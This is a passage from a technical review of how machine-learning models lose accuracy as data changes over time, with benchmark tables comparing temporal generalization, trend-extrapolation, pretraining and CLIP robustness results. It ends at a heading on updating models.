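A stream of dated examples has no natural boundaries, so Yao and colleagues slid a window of L periods along the T training periods and treated each position as a domain, which gives T − L + 1 domains. Seven periods and a window of three give five domains: periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives four for this case. The formula matches the appendix for the headline task, where four training years and a window of two give three domains. For some other tasks, the appendix lists fewer windows than the formula gives. Yearbook, for example, has ten windows of five years, though its 41 training years would allow 37.

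IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL drew training examples equally from every window, so periods that fall in more windows were sampled more often. In the seven-period example, periods 3, 4 and 5 each fall in three windows and period 7 in only one. If all periods are the same size, period 7 supplies 1/15 of the training examples, compared with 1/7 in standard training. Giving the most recent period less weight is a disadvantage whenever recent data most resembles the future.

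The choice of windows can change accuracy considerably. When Yao and colleagues used windows that did not overlap on the satellite images, GroupDRO's accuracy on later images rose from 43.9% to 48.7% and IRM's from 45.0% to 49.7%, though both were still well below the 54.1% of standard training. Across all six tasks and three methods, however, overlapping windows did better in 14 of 18 comparisons.

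### Thirteen methods on six tasks

Wild-Time's comparison also included four methods from continual learning, which train on the periods in date order. Fine-tuning continues training on each new period. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) and SI (synaptic intelligence) penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods. A-GEM keeps 1,000 old examples and is designed to keep the model accurate on them. The remaining methods were SimCLR and SwAV, which first learn from images without labels, and SWA, which averages a network's weights from different points in training.

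The table shows scores on the later years for nine of the thirteen methods. As before, mortality scores are AUROC multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages of correct predictions.

| Method | Yearbook | Satellite images | Readmission | Mortality | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| GroupDRO | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
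| IRM | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| CORAL | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 45.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

None of the twelve alternatives beat standard training on more than three of the six tasks. GroupDRO and CORAL beat it only on mortality, where CORAL led by 5.1 points. That lead is uncertain because standard training's score on this task varied widely between runs. The losses on paper titles are much clearer, since GroupDRO scored 6.8 points below standard training and the standard deviations across runs were 1.0 or less.

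The continual-learning methods did best on paper titles, and even plain fine-tuning gained 4.4 points. Adding later titles to the training data, which a developer could not have done at the time, gained 6.2 points. Yao and colleagues explain that training in date order pulls the final model towards the last few years, which helps if change is gradual. EWC, SI and A-GEM add protection against forgetting, but a test on titles from 2017 doesn't measure whether a model is still accurate on titles from 2007. Fine-tuning also gained 3.5 to 4.5 points on paper titles with two other networks, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. But on the satellite images, it lost between 7 and 10 points with all three networks tested.

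Other teams have found much the same. Madaan and colleagues tested GroupDRO, IRM and a version of CORAL on four of the Wild-Time datasets, updating each model as new years arrived. All three scored below standard training on all four datasets. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025), Liu, Miller and colleagues averaged accuracy on later data across seven datasets and got 72.7% for standard training, 69.2% for IRM and 68.1% for CORAL. IRM did better on Yearbook, though, scoring 94.5% against 88.5% for standard training, with a later split date than Wild-Time's.

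In a 2022 study, Lin Lawrence Guo and colleagues used MIMIC-IV records to predict deaths, length of stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. Methods that learn across domains did not make the models more robust than standard training did, even when they also used unlabelled new records. WILDS 2.0 extends WILDS with unlabelled data so that researchers can test methods that use such data on other tasks.

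### Why past stability is a weak guide

Unstable features can look stable when there are only a few periods. Suppose that between two periods "app" falls from 99% to 91% reliable as a sign of a technology headline, while "startup" rises from 91% to 99%. A model that counts both words equally is as reliable in the later period as in the earlier one, so IRM does not penalize it, although both links are changing. This is harder with more periods, because the changes have to cancel out in every one. But text contains many changing words, and the headline task has only four training years. Overlapping windows increase the number of domains without adding new periods.

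Even unlimited past data cannot show a change that hasn't started. The data would have provided no basis for IRM, GroupDRO or CORAL to discard "neural network attack" as a sign of computer security until machine-learning researchers adopted the phrase.

Developers also have to choose λ without seeing the future. For the main test, Yao and colleagues chose settings by checking scores on held-out examples from the training years. The penalty is meant to give up some accuracy on past data to gain accuracy later, but a model can score well on this check by using any feature that worked in the training years, including one that is about to stop working. The check therefore tends to favour weak penalties. Holding out the last few training years would better imitate the real problem, but it leaves less of the recent data for training, and the change between two past periods may not resemble the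 next one.

### Continuing a change: the rotating line

Invariant learning discards features whose link to the label changes. If that link changes in a regular way, a method that predicts the change can still use those features.

Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly around a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the two labels. The line turns by 18 degrees each period. A model whose line is off by φ degrees mislabels φ/180 of the points. If a developer keeps using a model that was exactly right in the latest period, it mislabels 10% of the points after one more period and 50% after five.

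The model is a vector w at right angles to the line. One way to continue the change is to repeat the last step of w:

w_(T+k) = w_T + k(w_T − w_(T−1))

| Periods ahead | Error of the latest model | Error after repeating the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 30% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 21.6% |

Repeating the last step helps, but the prediction falls behind because w moves around a circle while the formula moves it along a straight line. However many steps the formula takes, it never turns w more than 81 degrees from its direction in period T.

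A rotation multiplies the vector w_t by the same matrix K in every period, so w_(t+1) = Kw_t. If the past models are free of noise, a method that estimates K from them and applies it k times predicts the future line exactly. Several methods rely on the same idea, although most real models aren't single vectors on a circle.

### Methods that predict the next model

Nasery and colleagues introduced gradient interpolation in *Training for the Future* (2021). The network takes the date t as an extra input, so its output is F(x, t). Training adds a second term to the usual loss:

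ℓ(F(x, t), y) + λ ℓ(F(x, t − δ) + δ ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t, y)

The second term takes the output at a nearby date, δ away from date t, extends it in a straight line to t, and measures how wrong the result is. For each batch of examples, the algorithm searches a set range for the δ that makes the loss largest, then updates the network. This training makes the outputs change almost linearly over short spans of time, so the network should still work when a user enters a date just after the last training period.

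DRAIN predicts the next model's weights with a recurrent network, which processes the past models in order, one at a time. Koodos compresses each model's weights into a short code and fits a rule for how that code changes in continuous time, so it can handle unevenly spaced periods.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, also work with a compressed code z. They describe its path as a sum of simple motions:

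z(t) = Re Σ a_k e^(λ_k t), where λ_k = σ_k + iω_k

Each σ_k sets how fast a motion grows or decays, and each ω_k sets how fast it repeats. One motion with σ = 0 and ω equal to 18 degrees per period would be enough to describe the rotating line. FreKoo++ continues the slow, lasting motions into the future and holds the quick ones, which are more likely to be noise, at their last value. An earlier version, FreKoo, separated slow changes from fast ones with a Fourier transform, which requires evenly spaced periods.

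### Artificial and real data

The table gives error percentages from Yu and colleagues' tests with evenly spaced periods. The first two datasets are artificial, one with two crescent-shaped groups of points that rotate and one with rotating images of handwritten digits. The other two contain real data, one on the popularity of online news and one on the electricity market.

| Method | Points | Digits | News | Electricity |
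|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 23.0 |
| Latest period only | 14.9 | 17.2 | 36.0 | 25.8 |
| Gradient interpolation | 3.5 | 7.7 | 36.4 | 16.9 |
| DRAIN | 3.2 | 7.5 | 38.3 | 12.7 |
| Koodos | 1.3 | 7.0 | 33.5 | not tested |
| FreKoo | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 9.2 |
| FreKoo++ | 0.9 | 5.5 | 31.1 | 10.1 |

On the rotating points, every trend method cut the error by more than 80%. Large gains are also possible on real data. On the electricity data, FreKoo's error was 60% lower than that of standard training. On the news data, however, gradient interpolation and DRAIN did worse than standard training, and the best method improved on it by only 2.7 points. In this setting, methods have to predict only the next period, where extrapolation is safest.

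Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on periods at irregular intervals. DRAIN is designed for evenly spaced periods, and its error on the rotating points was 53.2%, about the same as guessing. The error was 13.5% for standard training, 2.8% for Koodos and 1.3% for FreKoo++. On Yearbook portraits, the errors were 8.6% for standard training, 10.5% for DRAIN, 6.6% for Koodos and 5.4% for FreKoo++.

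### Trends in large pretrained models

Predicting every weight becomes impractical as models grow. Developers often adapt a large pretrained model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, to each chosen weight matrix. In one test in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, the LoRA matrices had 225,026 trainable parameters. Applying Koodos to them raised the total to about 466 million. Koodos had an error of 11.9% on the rotating points in this test, far above the 1.3% Yu and colleagues report for it on their version of the task.

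The paper proposes a method called LoTiC that puts a small matrix between B and A and lets only that matrix change with time:

ΔW(t) = B F_t A, with F_t = exp(tM)

Here M is a learned matrix and exp is the matrix exponential, so each period multiplies F by the same matrix, as K does for the rotating line. LoTiC needed only 1,152 more trainable parameters than LoRA alone. After training on 15 periods, it had an average error of 0.6% on the next five. Koodos was accurate one period ahead, but then its decision boundary stopped turning.

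These are some of the paper's error percentages on real data:

| Task and pretrained model | Standard training | Fine-tuning in date order | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, DINOv2-L | 12.5 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Headlines, DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Headlines, Llama 3 8B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Paper titles, DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Paper titles, Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

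LoTiC halved the error on Yearbook, which has 20 training periods and covers decades of changing hairstyles and clothes. This is one of the strongest results from 2025 and 2026 on real data. On headlines, with four training years, the gain was under one point for the two models in the table. Switching from DistilBERT to Llama 3 lowered the headline error by about ten points, far more than any treatment of dates. But Llama 3 came out in 2024, so its pretraining text probably includes news from the test years, 2016 to 2018, and the test no longer shows how well it would handle news written after its training.

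### How much of the gain comes from the trend

Liu and colleagues tested whether the order of the periods matters. Their method, Temporal Experts Averaging, trains a base model on all periods. It then fine-tunes the model on each period separately, from the latest to the earliest, while limiting how far the weights can move. This produces one "expert" per period. The method finds the main directions in which the experts differ, forecasts where the next period will lie along those directions, and averages the experts' weights, counting the experts closest to the forecast more heavily.

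Liu and colleagues' method raised average accuracy across the seven datasets from 72.7% with standard training to 75.8%. Much of this improvement doesn't depend on a forecast. DiWA, a weight-averaging method that ignores dates, averaged about 74.1% across the same datasets, calculated from its seven scores (the paper prints 74.8%). When Liu and colleagues shuffled the training periods, which removed any trend, their method kept 7.0 points of its 7.5-point gain on Yearbook. It kept only 1.1 points of its 2.7-point gain on the satellite images, so the correct order mattered more there.

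Another part of the gain comes from recent data. The expert for the last training period, used alone, scored 54.6% on paper titles, compared with 52.4% for standard training and 55.2% for the full method. Fine-tuning on only the most recent period could therefore have achieved more than three-quarters of the gain.

In the same tests, gradient interpolation had the best Yearbook score, 96.4%, but did worse than standard training on all the larger datasets. On those datasets, Liu and colleagues applied it only to the network's final layer, because its fine-tuning stage could take 400 GPU hours per pass through the data on larger networks. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well the full method would work.

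### Why a network's weights are hard to extrapolate

For the rotating line, each direction of the line corresponds to one direction of w. A neural network's weights don't have this property, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's outputs. If two networks are trained separately on data from successive years, the difference between their weights may mostly reflect arbitrary differences of this kind rather than changes in the data.

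Madaan and colleagues tested weight extrapolation on artificial data in which the true relationship followed a smooth curve over time. It worked well for a linear model and poorly for a neural network. Starting each year's training from the previous year's model keeps successive weights close together. This improved every method they tried on news text, but it was not enough to make extrapolation work. On paper titles, the latest model scored 47.3%, an average of all past models scored 41.1%, and a model extrapolated from the last two scored 40.7%.

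Part of the problem was the step size. Madaan and colleagues first chose it without future data, taking the value that would have worked best for predicting the current period from earlier ones. They then used future data to find the ideal step size. It varied from month to month and was sometimes negative, meaning that moving the weights backwards would have worked better than continuing in the same direction.

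According to the table's caption, the latest model consistently did better than the alternatives on all datasets, but in the table itself EWC was slightly ahead on Yearbook (92.8% against 92.6%), and standard training on all past years was slightly ahead on the satellite images (32.8% against 32.3%). Madaan and colleagues did not run DRAIN or Koodos, which they thought required too much computation for models of this size, and LoTiC came later. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against simple arithmetic on weights than against trend methods in general.

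### Time vectors

Arithmetic on weights works better for filling gaps between known years. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the same pretrained model, T5, separately on each year. They call the change in weights a time vector:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Here θ_pre is the pretrained weights and θ_t is the weights after fine-tuning on year t. All the models start from the same pretrained weights, so their differences are more likely to be comparable. Vectors for neighbouring years pointed in more similar directions than those for distant years.

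To cover a year without data, a developer can average the vectors for an earlier and a later year and add the result to the pretrained weights. Nylund and colleagues did this for the task of identifying a politician's party from a tweet, using vectors from 2015 and 2020. These are the average F1 scores for the years in between:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 2015 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 2020 | 69.7 |
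| Equal average of the two | 77.7 |
| Best average for each year | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the test year | 83.4 |

The equal average recovered more than half of the loss without any examples from the years in question. The gains were small for predicting news text, where the models differed little to begin with.

Reaching a future year k takes more information. Nylund and colleagues started from a task model for year j and added the difference between two vectors from ordinary text, one for each year:

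τ_k ≈ α₁τ_j + (α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM)

This improved party identification and news summarization, mostly for the larger models and the more distant years. But τ_k^LM comes from unlabelled text written in year k, so the method needs data from the future year it targets. The researchers also tried 324 combinations of the three α values and reported the one that scored best on the target year. A good combination therefore exists, but the results don't establish that a developer could find it beforehand. Changing only α₁ also improved some scores, and this uses data from year k only to choose the value.

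Combining the yearly vectors into one model worked badly. With the smallest T5, a plain average of every year's vector had an F1 of 60.8 on party identification, compared with 71.0 for the best single-year model and 78.5 for a model trained on all years together.

### When a trend ends

Small errors in an estimated trend add up. If the line turns 18 degrees per period and a method estimates 17, it is off by 5 degrees after five periods, with an error rate of about 3%, and by 30 degrees after thirty, with an error rate of about 17%. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If none of the motions in their model grows, the bound on the error increases in proportion to how far ahead the method predicts. If one does grow, the bound can increase exponentially, so FreKoo++ penalizes growing motions in training.

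A method could continue seasonal patterns for longer, but they may be too weak to help much. Nylund and colleagues trained 58 models on single months of news and tested each on every month. Compared with the average for each test month, perplexity was about 4.4% lower for the model trained on that month, almost the same for models trained on the same calendar month in other years, and 0.8% higher for the rest. A perfect forecast of the seasons would therefore have lowered perplexity by less than 1%.

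Liu and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee good performance after a sudden change. A trend can also stop or reverse. If the line stops turning, the latest model makes no errors one period later, while a method that continues the rotation gets 10% of points wrong. If the line turns back, the latest model gets 10% wrong and the other method 20%. In this example, continuing the rotation lowers the error rate by ten percentage points if the trend lasts another period and raises it by ten if it does not, so it lowers the expected error only if the trend is more likely than not to last.

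## Whether broad pretraining makes models robust over time

Switching from DistilBERT to Llama 3 lowered the error on later headlines by about ten points, far more than any method that used dates. Results like this support the view that robustness comes more from large, varied training data than from a special training algorithm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early report on large pretrained models, argued that pretraining was a promising way to make models robust in general but might not help with changes over time. Later tests mostly support that caution. Pretraining usually raises accuracy on later data, but there is much less evidence that it slows the decline in accuracy over time. Many of the tests also used models whose pretraining data was newer than the test data.

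### Effective robustness

A model that does better on its original test set usually does better on shifted data too. A high score on shifted data may therefore show only that the model is good in general. Effective robustness, a measure from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), subtracts the score that an ordinary model of the same quality would get:

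ρ(f) = A_shifted(f) − β(A_in(f))

A_in(f) and A_shifted(f) are the accuracies of model f on the original and shifted data. The baseline β is a line fitted to the scores of many ordinary models.

For example, on Recht and colleagues' line for the original and re-created ImageNet test sets (new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2), a model that scores 75% on the old set should score about 63% on the new one. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is six points. Researchers usually fit the line to the logits of the accuracies, ln(A / (1 − A)), because the relationship is closer to a straight line on that scale (*Interpreting CLIP*, 2023).

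A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose an ordinary model scores 75% on the original data and 63% on the shifted data, and someone replaces a fifth of its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 classes. Its scores fall to about 60% and 50%. The line predicts 46% on the shifted data for a model that scores 60% on the original, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of four points. The 2020 paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data itself, which here is a loss of about 13 points.

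### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On the new ImageNet photographs, CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy, while most other models lost 12.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching images with their captions.

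Researchers ruled out dataset size as the cause of CLIP's robustness because, in earlier experiments, training on a random part of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test whether captions were the cause, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images and captions, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

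Fang and colleagues next used a more varied collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. They then trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. Its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's, even though it had no language model.

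Changing the test phrases improved robustness only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing would. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. That left the training distribution as the main cause of the robustness.

However, this measure may overstate CLIP's robustness. The baseline models were trained on ImageNet, which gives them an advantage on the original test that they lose on the others. CLIP never had that advantage. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) predicts shifted accuracy from several in-distribution tests, chosen to cover the different models' training data. CLIP's apparent gain shrinks under this comparison.

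### Variety, or examples of the test domain

A varied dataset might teach a model features that work on unfamiliar images, or it might just contain images like those in the test. The difference matters for ageing because a dataset collected today can include drawings as well as photographs, but not next year's products.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP on about 200 million web images plus ImageNet, then again without the 8.3 million images that were closer to a test set of sketches than any ImageNet training image was. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so the removed images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

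But many other drawings were still in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. It showed that at least 6.4% of one of the earlier pruned datasets consisted of renditions. They then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets:

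| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not have prevented it. The model still learned something about drawings from photographs, since its 17.8% accuracy was well above chance. But most of the apparent generalization to a new domain came from having that domain in the training data.

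### Satellite images from later years

Unlike those image tests, the satellite task in WILDS involves the passage of time. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), simple classifiers trained on CLIP's features did not clearly rise above the trend line on this task. Fine-tuned pretrained models scored higher on both old and new images but also stayed on the line. The paper suggests that CLIP's web images included few satellite pictures.

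CLIP's scores without training on the task support that explanation. The table combines results from WILDS, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) and *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025). The last row uses FLYP, a fine-tuning method that keeps CLIP's original training objective.

| Model | Training years | Later years | Worst region, later years |
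|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training in WILDS | 59.7% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| CLIP, no task training | 28.0% | – | 23.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 73.3% | – | 46.0% |
| CLIP, original and fine-tuned weights averaged | 74.8% | – | 49.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned with FLYP | – | 63.3% | 46.0% |

Fine-tuned CLIP is about ten points more accurate on later images than the original WILDS model, which was pretrained on ImageNet. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes ImageNet as 400 times smaller than CLIP's training set. In the worst region, CLIP with averaged weights did slightly better than the WILDS control model, which had trained partly on later images and scored 48.6%.

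The gap between old and new images does not seem to have narrowed. CLIP scores 73.3% on the training years and 63.3% on the later ones, a gap of ten points, compared with 6.7 for the WILDS model. This comparison is rough because the two CLIP scores come from different papers and fine-tuning methods, but it agrees with the trend-line result, in which pretraining improved both scores together.

The fine-tuning method has mattered less than the choice of model. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) reports an out-of-distribution score of 41.3% for its method, FLYP, against 40.4% and 39.4% for two alternatives. *AutoFT* (2024) used a large CLIP model to beat every earlier entry on the task's leaderboard. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which used a smaller CLIP model, the new method tied with a simpler baseline for the best worst-region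 accuracy.

### Three drift matrices

Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 image models and about 20 text models over time. They used three datasets:

- 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, to be sorted by sex.
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, whose star ratings the models had to predict.
- Titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025, to be sorted into seven subject categories.

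For each dataset, they filled in a drift matrix, a table of scores by training and test period. Each model trained on all data up to its cutoff, so models in successive rows share most of their training data. The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, the future score is the average over all later test periods, and the loss is the difference between the two. They repeated each run with five random seeds for the portraits and three for the text.

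Twelve of the image models were trained from scratch: simple networks that treat an image as a list of numbers, convolutional networks that look for local patterns, residual networks that add shortcuts between layers, and vision transformers. Each came in three sizes. The other nine were frozen encoders. These are some of the portrait results:

| Model | In-distribution | Future | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
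| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 87.0% | 74.7% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| Smallest simple network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |

The paper's text gives the smallest network's starting accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 62.3% in another. Its results table shows that 62.3% is the future score, and adding back the 7.1 points lost gives a starting accuracy of 69.4%.

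Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to the features each design tends to learn. In their account, convolutional networks pick out small, sharp details that separate the classes well in the training years but go out of date first, while frozen encoders rely on coarser, more stable features. Maps of which pixels affected the output support the claim about convolutional networks. As the training period grew from 1950 to 1970, the pixels that affected the convolutional network's output narrowed to the eyes, while those that affected the simple network's output stayed spread over the whole picture.

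A lower starting score explains the frozen encoders' smaller losses just as well. A straight line through the twelve networks trained from scratch is roughly

future accuracy = 0.74 × starting accuracy + 10.

Each extra point of accuracy on earlier portraits corresponds to only about three-quarters of a point on later ones, so a model that starts lower loses less. All nine frozen encoders lie within two points of the line describing this relationship. By this measure they have almost no effective robustness, and all were less accurate on later portraits than even the small convolutional network.

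The averages also include models trained on only the first few years of portraits, which did little better than guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks. Freezing may also have put the encoders at a disadvantage, since the portraits were only 32 pixels square and most such encoders are trained on larger images.

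On the Amazon reviews, the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 degraded least over time. Its squared error, with each star rating weighted equally, rose by 0.043 to 0.849. A small transformer's error rose by 0.090, but only to 0.776, so it still predicted later reviews better than DeBERTa-v3.

On the research papers, most models lost about 3 points of AUROC from starting scores of 97 or 98. The loss looks small partly because the starting scores were close to the maximum. For one typical model, the shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled, from 2.4 to 5.1 points. Two frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

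Holzinger and Colletti list several limits of their study. The model families differ in size as well as design, and on the portraits the smallest simple, convolutional and residual networks lost less than their larger versions. They ran no significance tests and did not isolate the features responsible for the losses. All the text models they trained took input from the same pretrained encoder, RoBERTa, so the text results can't show what happens without pretraining.

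### Pretrained models of health records

Hospital data provide better evidence that pretraining slows ageing. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on patient records from Stanford's hospitals to predict the medical codes for a patient's next day, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then froze the networks and trained a logistic regression on their outputs for four tasks.

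In the main experiment, both pretraining and task training used records from 2009 to 2012, so the tests on 2013 to 2021 covered years that no part of the model had seen. The comparison model was a logistic regression on features based on counts of each patient's codes. The table shows how much AUROC fell on later patients:

| Task | Count-based features | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more, mean loss | 4.5% | 1.3% |
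| Transfer to intensive care, 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days, 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

On the first two tasks, the pretrained model scored higher at the start and its score fell less over time, so a low starting score can't explain the smaller drop. It also mostly matched or beat networks of the same design trained directly on each task, which suggests that the pretraining itself helped. On the readmission task, however, the pretrained model's score fell more. Its predicted probabilities were not consistently more reliable, even where it ranked patients better.

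That result came from pretraining a model of at most 42 million parameters on many patients from one health system, and it is unclear whether it extends to broad web data. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* uses a similar time split, pretraining and training a model on sleep recordings from before 2020 and testing it on patients from 2020 onwards. The model still predicted death, heart failure and dementia well, though the later patients had a short follow-up.

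At a 2023 symposium on machine learning for health, some participants suggested that pretraining on diverse data from around the world would leave nothing out of distribution. *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024), which records the discussion, gives the objections that COVID-19 would still have been new to such a model and that a fine-tuned model can still suffer concept shift.

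### When the future is in the pretraining data

Researchers often test pretrained models on old benchmarks, as they did with Llama 3 and the headlines. If the pretraining text includes the test years, those years have positive weights in the mixture Σ λ_t P_t that describes all the model's training data. The time split then separates the labelled training examples from the test years, but not the pretraining text. Other text from those years is enough to cause this, even if no test questions leaked.

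The research-paper results have this problem. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so even a classifier whose labelled papers stop in 2000 starts from an encoder trained on much later vocabulary. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses partly to this. Guo and colleagues point out a similar problem in their second experiment, where larger pretraining sets improved the transformer. The smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, just before the test years of 2020 and 2021, so the gain may come from newer data as well as more data.

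The same problem makes the portrait result more convincing. Several of the frozen encoders were trained on images collected after 2013, the year of the last portraits. If the later images had any effect, they should have helped, but these encoders still showed almost no effective robustness.

A fair test would control the dates of the pretraining data, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues controlled for drawings. To measure robustness after 2015, researchers could prepare three models of the same design:

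1. One with no pretraining.
2. One pretrained only on text from before 2016.
3. One pretrained on the same amount of text from all years, including the test years.

An experiment could train three models on the same labelled examples from before 2016 and test them on later ones. The first would have no pretraining, the second would be pretrained only on older text, and the third would also be pretrained on text from the test years. Suppose they score 70%, 76% and 80%, respectively. Then pretraining on older text adds six points, and pretraining on text from the test years adds another four. Scores on held-out examples from before 2016 would show whether the six points are effective robustness or just the result of a better model.

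Crawl dates are good enough for this purpose, even though they are a poor guide to a page's age, because a snapshot from 2015 can't contain anything written later. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues did part of the experiment with their four versions of C4 and found that the date of the pretraining data affects the result.

### Models that stop at a given date

Several groups have recently trained language models only on text available up to a given date, mainly to prevent lookahead bias, in which a model "predicts" a past event after training on text that reveals the outcome. These models could also serve as the second kind of model in the design above.

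In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, two series of models that each use only text available up to a given date. Despite this restriction, the models matched or beat widely used models such as BERT on language benchmarks. The researchers also used ChronoBERT to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news. Investments based on its predictions had a Sharpe ratio, or return relative to risk, comparable to that of investments based on leading unrestricted language models. They conclude that lookahead bias was modest in this task, but warn that it depends on the model and the application. Because their test used the models available at each point in time, it provides little evidence about how a model ages without updates.

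A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), also restricts the fine-tuning data by date. The training data for its earliest model ends in 1999, which leaves more than two decades of unseen text for testing. The paper suggests estimating lookahead bias by comparing these models with models of similar size trained without a date cutoff, such as Llama 3.2 3B. That comparison isolates the bias less well than the design above, because the models also differ in the amount and quality of their training data.

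*NoLBERT* (2025) also limits how old its training data can be, using only text from 1976 to 1995, with text from 1996 for validation. Older text can mislead a model about later usage. In the early 1900s, "running a program" meant organizing an event, but now it usually means executing computer code. A broad historical collection mixes the two meanings, so including text from more periods can make a phrase's meaning less clear for any one period.

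The closest match to the proposed design is *DatedGPT* (2026), a set of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, and its instruction data has the same cutoff. Because the models share a design and an amount of training text, researchers could fine-tune all twelve on one dated task and measure how the pretraining date alone changes scores on later years. Pretraining each model took about 2,000 GPU hours, so many laboratories could afford to add a matching set trained on text from all years. The result might not apply to much larger models, since the effect of the pretraining date in the C4 experiments depended on model size.

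## Updating models as new data arrives

Instead of trying to build a model that lasts, developers can keep changing it. They have four main ways to do so:

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Old and new data, and the full cost of training each time | The whole model | It costs too much to repeat often, so the model ages in between |
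| Continual training | The previous model, new data and usually some old data | The model's weights | The model forgets older material |
| Retrieval | A searchable collection of current documents | Only the model's input | The search misses the right document, or the model does not use it |
| Adaptation without labels | New inputs | Some or all of the weights | The model learns from its own mistakes |

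### What continuing saves over starting again

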